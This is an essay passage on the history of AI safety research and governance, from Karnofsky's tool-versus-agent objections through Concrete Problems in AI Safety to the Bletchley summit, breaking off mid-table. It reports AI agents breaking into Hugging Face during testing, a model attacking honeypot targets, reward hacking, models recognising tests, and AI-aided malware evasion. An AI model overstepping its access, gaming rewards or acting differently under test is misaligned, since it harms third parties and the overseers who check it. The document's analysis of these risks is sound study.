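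An institute that thought most designs for a superintelligence would be fatal had therefore helped a company that wanted to build one. Legg took the danger seriously, and someone else might have funded him anyway, so this was not necessarily hypocrisy. But the introduction shows that the Summits helped builders as much as they helped people who wanted to restrain them. Thiel also talked with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress, and Hagey counts those conversations among the origins of OpenAI.

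People who were there disagree about why Yudkowsky's warnings spread so well. Zack Davis, a programmer who met other readers of Overcoming Bias after the 2008 Summit, later published his correspondence with a *New York Times* reporter. In it, he argued that Yudkowsky became more influential than Kurzweil because he taught a way of reasoning about probability that engineers found credible, whereas promises of immortality reminded them of religion. Michael Vassar, who ran the institute after that Summit, told the same reporter he thought Kurzweil had the better record of predictions, and that demand for apocalyptic warnings had raised Yudkowsky's reputation faster than his record justified. Both explanations are personal impressions, but in both, the warning had more appeal than the transhumanist hopes that came with it.

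### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky spent years doubting the Singularity Institute's case before he put money behind it. He and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence of results. That year he met some of Yudkowsky's supporters, who pointed him to Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. When he tried such arguments on friends, they generally found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the institute was not a strong choice for a donor.

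Karnofsky's post on LessWrong in May 2012 gave three main objections. In the first, he imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its superintelligence would be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most suitable experts had checked it. He still thought the chance of disaster was over 90 per cent once someone switched the machine on. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice. The institute's proof would have to be right the first time, without any experiments.

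Karnofsky also asked why a superintelligence should have goals at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. He thought almost all software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people design a safe agent later.

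Some of the institute's supporters replied that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably ignore a theory of Friendliness too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching such systems. This would have shifted attention from the machine's goals to its misuse by people.

His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific events. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone was using the internet. He wrote that programmers judge a program's intelligence largely by how helpful it is, so a successful AI might turn out friendly without a separate theory of friendliness. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

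Karnofsky also had doubts about the institute, from which someone had stolen $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation, and noted that the institute's leaders rejected it too. Muehlhauser accepted the complaints about past management and said the institute had not yet answered the other objections clearly.

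A systems administrator gave one of the best replies on the tool question in the comments. He described writing programs that answered a question, then letting them act without him once they answered reliably. AI companies later did much the same, first selling chatbots that answered questions, then letting them run code and operate websites because customers wanted the work done for them.

### Why he changed his mind

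In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky writes that in 2012 he assumed AI researchers ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, got to know people in the field, and found that many were uninterested or worried about seeming unserious.

The reception of *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised Karnofsky more. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, since its message was close to the institute's. Instead Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and saw none in the field use his distinction between tools and agents. The Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He had also learned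 more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (September 2016) wrote that no academic field could claim to be the main source of expertise on AI risks. He had gone from sceptic to advocate, and he called this change a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on those risks.

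Karnofsky had predicted that experts would have a refutation, and he gave up that prediction when he could not find one. This is to his credit, but the absence of a refutation does not make an argument true. His first objection, about trusting an untested theory, was still a good one, and it was a reason to prefer experiments on real systems to the institute's approach.

Karnofsky also had some ties to the community. He had enjoyed Overcoming Bias for years, and by 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a former researcher at Bostrom's institute who by then worked for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky judged that his social circle had played a relatively minor part, though this is hard for anyone to judge about himself. He still asked awkward questions. In a 2013 strategy meeting, published as Open Philanthropy (2013), he pressed Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on who was doing what. Yudkowsky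 said he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI quickly, perhaps first on Facebook. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the science advisers who joined Karnofsky in talks with Yudkowsky's institute that year.

### A study of how the field reproduces itself

By 2022 the AI safety field had enough money to attract the attention of social scientists. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, began examining the field that year with four colleagues at Princeton. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she says they started by looking at the Future Fund, the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

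For their 2024 ethnography, *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and her colleagues observed web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and analysed the community's research. They concluded that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes rules for such research, highlights their findings that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group had great influence on policy.

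The study describes four mechanisms that could each preserve the early safety community's priorities. The first is online community-building, through forums and career advice. Newcomers read the same few books, meet others who have read them, and apply for the jobs that advisers recommend. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Asya reports that, of 329 people, 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent the careers service 80,000 Hours, 11 per cent Yudkowsky's writing and 4 per cent Bostrom's. One person she describes received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later decided that deceptive AI, a danger Bostrom had called a treacherous turn, was the biggest problem, and he founded the laboratory Apollo Research to test for it.

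This survey shows that early writers still recruit people, but the funder chose the respondents, partly to evaluate its own grants. Nobody knows what the respondents would have done without those writers. A training programme with too many good applicants could provide better evidence by admitting some by lottery. If the winners were more likely than the losers to be working on misalignment five years later, the programme had probably influenced them.

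The choice of forecasting questions can preserve early priorities. The 2008 Oxford survey estimated the probability of extinction from AI but not of permanent tyranny. A donor comparing dangers will find it easier to argue for one that already has an estimate. Someone could test this by sorting a forecasting platform's questions by danger and year, then checking whether grants tended to follow them. If the grants tended to come first, that would suggest that forecasters were responding to donors.

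Research papers can have a similar effect if the people who judge them already accept the main premises. Those people may ask whether a paper makes progress on misalignment without asking whether misalignment deserves the effort. Researchers could test for this by sending anonymized manuscripts to reviewers inside and outside the community. If insiders rated papers that challenged an early premise much lower than outsiders did, but the two groups rated other papers similarly, that would be evidence of bias.

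Prizes let a sponsor choose the question and the judges, so they tend to attract work on what already worries the sponsor. But a sponsor can also pay for disagreement. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to people who substantially changed its estimates of the risk from AI, though FTX collapsed before the contest closed. The best test of such a prize would be whether the winning criticism changed what the sponsor funded.

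An ethnography can show how these mechanisms work, but not how strong they are. Ahmed and her colleagues began with the Future Fund, so they were more likely to find people with links to effective altruism. Research that started in 2022 also cannot show whether a priority from 2004 survived because people inherited it or because they examined the argument again and found it sound.

Ahmed is critical of the AI safety community. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says its ideas receive far more funding than work on everyday harms, but gives no totals. She also says about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that donors pay for journalists' fellowships in major newsrooms. Even so, she told Overthink that the community was using foundations, think tanks and opinion polls much as other groups always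 have.

### The price of working apart

Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, argues that the field has become dangerously insular. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and work with one another, and some publish on LessWrong instead of in journals. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Choosing acquaintances saves time, but it gives good outside candidates less chance, and mistaken ideas may meet less resistance.

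The article's best evidence concerns particular lines of research. Specialists in language software complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, were rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with experiments on apes and language fifty years ago. Those experimenters wanted to find language and read too much into the apes' behavior. People who already fear deceptive machines could make the same mistake, although this does not mean that every report of scheming is wrong.

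Insularity may also hurt the community politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the community for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action.

The case for independence is strongest for the early years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A young researcher who wanted to study superintelligence in 2005 might have waited more than a decade for a university department to approve. Private donors funded Yudkowsky and a few others to work on it in the meantime, and Karnofsky's search for experts suggests that this work did not duplicate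 an existing field.

Researchers who bypass peer review now usually justify it by saying the process is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science can also be poor, since overworked reviewers sometimes hand the job to a chatbot. These are good reasons to find quicker outside critics, but they don't justify doing without them. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

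Working independently of academia was also easier to justify for misalignment than for the other dangers. In 2005 hardly anyone at a university was studying how to give a superintelligence safe goals, but many scholars knew about dictatorships, arms control, fraud and discrimination. A community that wanted to understand misuse or concentration of power could have learned a great deal from those scholars.

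## What changed when machine-learning researchers joined?

The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, which helped to change Karnofsky's mind, also produced an open letter. Over 8,000 people signed it, asking AI researchers to work on making their systems safe and useful as well as more capable. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described this research in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the three already belonged to the safety community: Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute. But all three took advice from a much wider group, including an economist, a law professor, Demis Hassabis and Bill Hibbard.

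Russell and his colleagues began their list with employment, asking which jobs machines would take first, whether the resulting inequality would follow lines of race, class and gender, and whether a basic income would help. On law, they wrote that if self-driving cars halved the 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They also asked how to protect privacy from machines that can interpret phone calls and camera footage, and whether oppressors or terrorists would favour autonomous weapons.

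"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure the specification is the right one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt again. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means being able to correct it once it is running. The paper's long-term section applied the same four headings to machines that might surpass people, and included older questions such as how to stop a system from resisting shutdown.

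Russell and his colleagues justified the long-term work as insurance. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and by the same reasoning, a modest research budget is justified if the chance of very powerful AI is not negligible. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

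The open letter made much weaker claims than Bostrom's book, which helps to explain why so many people signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of modern neural networks, all signed. LeCun later dismissed fears of an AI takeover. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone worried about superintelligence.

### Accidents in ordinary systems

A year later, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned part of this agenda into experiments people could run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discussed "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

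| Problem | How the cleaning robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask people about every object, so it throws out a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
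| Distributional shift | It learned to clean offices, and its methods are dangerous in a factory |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when designers give the system the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when designers know what they want but checking for it often is impractical. The other failures come from how the system learns or from using what it learned in an unfamiliar setting.

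None of this requires a fast takeoff or a machine with a decisive lead. Amodei and his colleagues mentioned Bostrom's superintelligent agents but thought such extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They expected work on practical problems to be useful whether the danger was near or distant.

Their discussion of side effects shows how they worked. A designer could penalize the robot for any change in the office since the start, but the robot would then try to prevent all changes, including those people make. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

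Another idea was to penalize the robot's influence, using a measure called empowerment, which is how much information the robot's choice of actions could convey to its future surroundings. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not press it. If somebody in the room writes down everything the robot does, its measured influence is at the maximum, even if it does no harm. Researchers could look for better measures and test them on simulated robots, whereas nobody had been able to test a plan for a Friendly superintelligence.

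### From wireheading to reward hacking

The idea of reward hacking grew out of wireheading, the problem of an AI tampering with its own score, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2001. Amodei and colleagues treated wireheading as one case of a much more common problem. Any measure of success is an imperfect substitute for what the designer wants, and a system strongly optimized for the measure may raise it without doing the job.

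"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then pour bleach down the drain. Hibbard's happiness recognizer, which Yudkowsky thought would reward an AI for making tiny smiling mannequins, fits another of the paper's categories, in which the system exploits errors in a learned idea of success. Researchers had already seen real cases. One program that designed circuits by trial and error was supposed to produce a clock, but produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

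That program had no understanding of itself and no access to its own score. Wireheading had seemed a danger from minds clever enough to alter themselves, but reward hacking can happen in almost any system that learns from a score. This gave ordinary engineers a reason to care, because reward hacking makes products worse, as when a robot closes its eyes.

The remedies changed too. In the Friendly AI tradition, the solution was to design a mind that would not want to tamper with its goals. Amodei and his colleagues suggested partial defences, such as limiting the maximum reward, combining several measures of success, or using a second system to look for flaws in the first one's score. They admitted that these had gaps. A limit on rewards, for instance, would not stop the robot from closing its eyes.

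The change also had a drawback. People can usually correct a small system after it misbehaves, so experiments on small systems provide little evidence about a system that nobody can correct, which was Yudkowsky's main concern. Amodei and his colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they warned that a more capable system might have a reason to coerce the person who gives out its rewards.

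"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) did not identify the dangers it describes independently of the early safety community. It thanks Karnofsky, Legg and Toby Ord for their comments, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported co-author Paul Christiano. The paper supports research on discrimination, privacy and deliberate abuse, but leaves them aside as neighbouring subjects.

### The return of misuse

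In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the results a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They noted that AI safety research dealt with unintended harm, and they studied deliberate harm instead. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, which excluded superintelligence.

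The safety community took up this subject voluntarily. Seven of the 26 authors worked at Bostrom's institute and four at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Others came from OpenAI, a cybersecurity company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The argument for putting misalignment first had been about superintelligence, so people could accept it and still study how criminals might use weaker systems.

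Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into three domains:

- Digital security covers attacks on computers and the people who use them. A swindler can send a million identical emails that fool hardly anyone, or research one victim and write a convincing message. AI can do the research, so the swindler no longer has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well.
- Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines. One person can't steer thousands of small drones, but software might.
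- Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. They worried most about authoritarian states, but also thought that these methods could make honest public debate harder in democracies.

The machine-learning researchers expected AI to let more people carry out attacks, and there is now good evidence that it does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, apparently Russian spies, had AI agents test its malware against security software and rebuild it until the software no longer detected it. In another case, criminals stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concluded that individuals could now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people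 a year earlier.

These were the most striking cases the company had found, not typical ones, so we can't use them to estimate how much AI has increased crime overall. The Russian group would probably have been dangerous without AI. Still, the cases closely fit the 2018 forecast, although such campaigns took more than five years to appear.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI acted on similar fears in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. On familiar topics such as Brexit, the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. Dario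 Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage worked on both the misuse report and this release.

OpenAI first released a version about a thirteenth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains why OpenAI chose this "staged release", which gave people time to look for misuse before the next version came out. EFF thought the company had handled the announcement badly, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

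By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. Releasing the full version seemed to add little risk, because people surveyed by Cornell researchers rated its text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10).

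OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95 per cent of GPT-2's output, but thought this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector also mistakes 5 per cent of human posts for GPT-2's. It would flag 95 posts by GPT-2 and 495 by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human.

The nine months may have been quiet because caution worked or because the model was too weak to be much use to criminals. The second explanation seems more likely, since OpenAI had admitted from the start that other researchers could build something similar. Companies have since released far more capable models to the public.

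By 2026, companies were limiting which users could access powerful AI abilities. In February, OpenAI began a programme for trusted cybersecurity workers (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organizations, to find and fix flaws in important software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no plans to offer the model to everyone. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

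Later in the year, Anthropic offered the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public can use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities of its model Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the first testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies.

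The safeguards for everyone else have improved but are not perfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, which is why OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect abuse.

### What safety researchers feared and studied

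As the field grew, its members came to disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely one was. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012 to 2014 found that technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7 per cent, while people in more speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put it at around 20 per cent. Those who thought the question silly may not have replied, so both figures could be too high.

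For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Most of the 135 worked at leading organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom's institute and Open Philanthropy. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios for how it happened and an "other" category.

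In one familiar scenario, a superintelligence seizes control. In another, many AI systems seek influence and eventually escape human control together. In a third, slower scenario, people hand over more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured targets and neglect what matters. The remaining scenarios are a war that AI makes possible or makes worse, and deliberate misuse of AI.

The researchers disagreed considerably about which of the five scenarios was most likely, and most were unsure of their own answers. Bostrom's scenario no longer dominated, even among people at institutions that he and Yudkowsky had founded. But three of the scenarios still involved systems with the wrong goals, so the survey is better evidence that researchers disagreed about how misalignment would cause a disaster than that they had moved away from misalignment. The scenarios also overlapped, since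 a misaligned system could start a war.

Published research focused on very different risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers, kept 383 after reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, and sorted those by the risks they addressed. The most common risk was noise and outliers, as when a program misreads a blurred photograph. The next most common were a lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control, unsafe exploration, attacks that fool a system and changes in the data. Undesirable behaviour, which includes an AI resisting correction, was the least common of the eight types.

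These results depend on what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted as AI safety. They searched for the word "robust", which brings in many papers about noisy data by people who may never have considered themselves safety researchers. They also left out LessWrong and most non-peer-reviewed papers, as they acknowledged. The review is good evidence that engineers were doing much safety work without assuming that AI threatened human existence, but it can't show that the older community had changed its priorities.

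None of the eight types covers misuse, such as using AI to write malware that harms someone else. Tricking a face-recognition system is different because it attacks the AI itself. The same pair compared safety and ethics papers in 2026 and found that research on malicious use had since grown.

The meaning of "AI safety" has widened in a similar way. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace it from the long-term control of superintelligence to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. They prefer to reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack, because the two require different methods. For example, a checksum can reveal that static has garbled a message, but it won't stop a forger, who can calculate a new checksum for the altered message.

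### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines were 30 to 50 years or more from becoming smarter than people, but no longer thought so. Recent language models had impressed him because they stored far more knowledge than any one person has, with far fewer connections than a human brain. He also said that identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it instantly, whereas people share knowledge slowly.

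Hinton thought fake pictures and text would soon leave people unable to tell what was true, and that AI would take many jobs. He saw no easy way to stop bad actors from using it, and he feared autonomous weapons. He also worried that a system able to set its own subgoals might make gaining power one of them, because power helps with almost any goal. Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2007.

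Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, as well as losing control of AI. In his essay "How Rogue AIs may Arise", he wrote that someone might deliberately give a system a destructive goal, or that the system might acquire one by accident, and he gave wireheading as one example. He also feared that a few people or companies would control the technology.

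The two men therefore warned about both misalignment and misuse, and Bengio also warned about concentrated power. Neither had come to the subject through transhumanism, which matters when judging how much the movement's origins can explain. They had changed their minds mainly because of what language models could already do.

Hinton and Bengio knew as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, so their surprise at the speed of progress deserves a lot of weight. They had less expertise in weapons, politics or how to control a superintelligence. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same work, thought their fears of losing control were greatly exaggerated, so reputation alone can't settle the disagreement.

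### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents behaved somewhat as Omohundro had predicted. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well agents could turn software flaws into working attacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that two models were involved and that OpenAI paused some development for two weeks. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards then on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

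Like Omohundro's chess robot, the agents broke into computers they had no permission to use. This may also be a case of reward hacking, because OpenAI responded by testing whether its models would cheat on hard tasks. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not released them to customers, but they attacked real computers belonging to another company.

The match is not perfect. OpenAI had told the agents to develop attacks, so their work, unlike a chess robot's, already included breaking into computers. The agents did not take over the world or prevent anyone from stopping them. OpenAI could change its methods afterwards, whereas Yudkowsky had feared a first failure that would leave no chance to learn from it.

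In preparing Astra for release, OpenAI planned for malicious users and for unauthorized actions by the model. It added "honeypots", tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding security systems, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after these targets in 56 per cent of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues proposed almost the same test, which they called "trip wires". They warned that a capable enough system might recognize the trap, avoid it and do harm in a less obvious way. Astra's perfect score could therefore mean either that it respects the rules or that it noticed the test. As a further safeguard, OpenAI released Astra with monitors that check its reasoning and actions and stop work that appears unauthorized.

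## What changed when governments joined?

Before 2023, AI companies and private donors mostly decided which dangers of advanced AI deserved attention. Governments then took over part of that decision, although the founders had wanted governments to stay out. Officials gave top priority to misuse, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks. They kept misalignment on the list, usually calling it "loss of control", and left most present-day harms to other laws and agencies.

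### The Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They wrote that particular risks arise at the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and that the harm could be catastrophic. It could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation.

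A worry that Yudkowsky had once discussed with a few hundred people on a mailing list was now in a diplomatic text, alongside the deliberate attacks that the 2018 misuse report had described. The declaration also has a paragraph on fairness, bias, privacy and accountability, which the signatories called critically important. But they welcomed other bodies' work on those subjects and focused their own agenda on frontier AI, where they planned to share evidence of the risks, improve tests, and base policies on the results.

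Before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and digital-rights groups, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that a few large companies had dominated the preparations while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say. Their examples were people fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender according to their postcode. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day, asking whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for the patient. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the discussion as "broad and inclusive".

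Although a two-day meeting needs a narrow subject, the critics were right about the agenda. It mattered more than the signatories' acknowledgement of the harms in the letter because lasting institutions grew out of it. Britain turned a temporary taskforce into an AI Safety Institute that tests new models, and the United States set up its own. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

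Later hosts widened the subject and dropped "safety" from the summit's title. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and stressed fair access to data and computing power. Neither summit replaced the work on frontier risks that governments had started at Bletchley.

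### Loss of control as a malfunction

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a regular review of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. They sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, to which they gave roughly this much space:

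| Category | Risks | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | 26 |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control | 13 |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs, effects on people's ability to think and choose for themselves | 12 |

Bengio and colleagues place loss of control, the early safety community's main concern, under malfunctions. They define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Loss of control has about eight pages, more than any other single risk, but malicious use as a whole has half the space. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, by contrast, had treated a machine with the wrong goals as the problem people had to solve first.

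The category also suggests a different danger from the one Bostrom described. A malfunction is a fault in a product. The other risk in the category is unreliable systems, such as chatbots that invent facts. Bostrom's treacherous machine would work extremely well, but for a purpose its makers did not choose. Readers may reasonably expect engineers to find and repair a malfunction, but Bostrom feared that such a machine would hide its purpose until nobody could fix it.

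Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant abilities such as working without supervision. The break-in at Hugging Face five months after the review did not meet the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop its agents.

The 2026 edition covers less than the first, from January 2025. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier, where they thought the evidence was thinnest and a careful review most useful. For the broader effects, they pointed readers to a United Nations scientific panel. The panel published its first findings in July 2026, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists human rights, democracy and child safety among the subjects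 covered. Bengio, who leads the report, also co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

This division of labour is sensible as long as governments act on both reviews. But a risk moved to the broader review may have less influence, because national institutes and companies have built their tests around the frontier. The 2026 edition has no chapter on governments that misuse AI themselves, and Bengio said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that such questions of power get less attention than they deserve.

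The early community had a small part in this work. Anders Sandberg, who wrote to the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, was one of its 71 informal reviewers. Most of the others came from universities, companies and newer institutes.

### Dangers that officials can test for

Officials who want to act on a danger need a way to tell whether a particular model poses it. For biological weapons, researchers can test this by giving the same laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with a web browser and the other with a browser and the model. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed in the first group and 30 of 100 in the second. The model has then raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. The tasks can be harmless steps that resemble the dangerous ones, so nobody has to make a weapon.

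An AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is even easier to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Misalignment is much harder to measure, partly because, they report, models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Governments also had practical reasons to focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They already had weapons scientists, intelligence agencies and secret information about such attacks, which companies lacked. Politicians of different parties, and even rival countries, could agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but not on what counts as fair treatment by a hiring program. Testing whether models could help people make weapons also required little change to companies' business, since few paying customers want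 that help.

But testability cannot be the whole explanation. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru measured discrimination by face-analysis software to a tenth of a percentage point, more precisely than anyone has measured the risk of a pandemic from AI. Officials and companies also required a danger to be very large and preferably new.

OpenAI stated these requirements openly in its Preparedness Framework. In the version of April 2025, it said that it would track an ability closely if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to repair. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three abilities qualified:

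| Ability | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process itself |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
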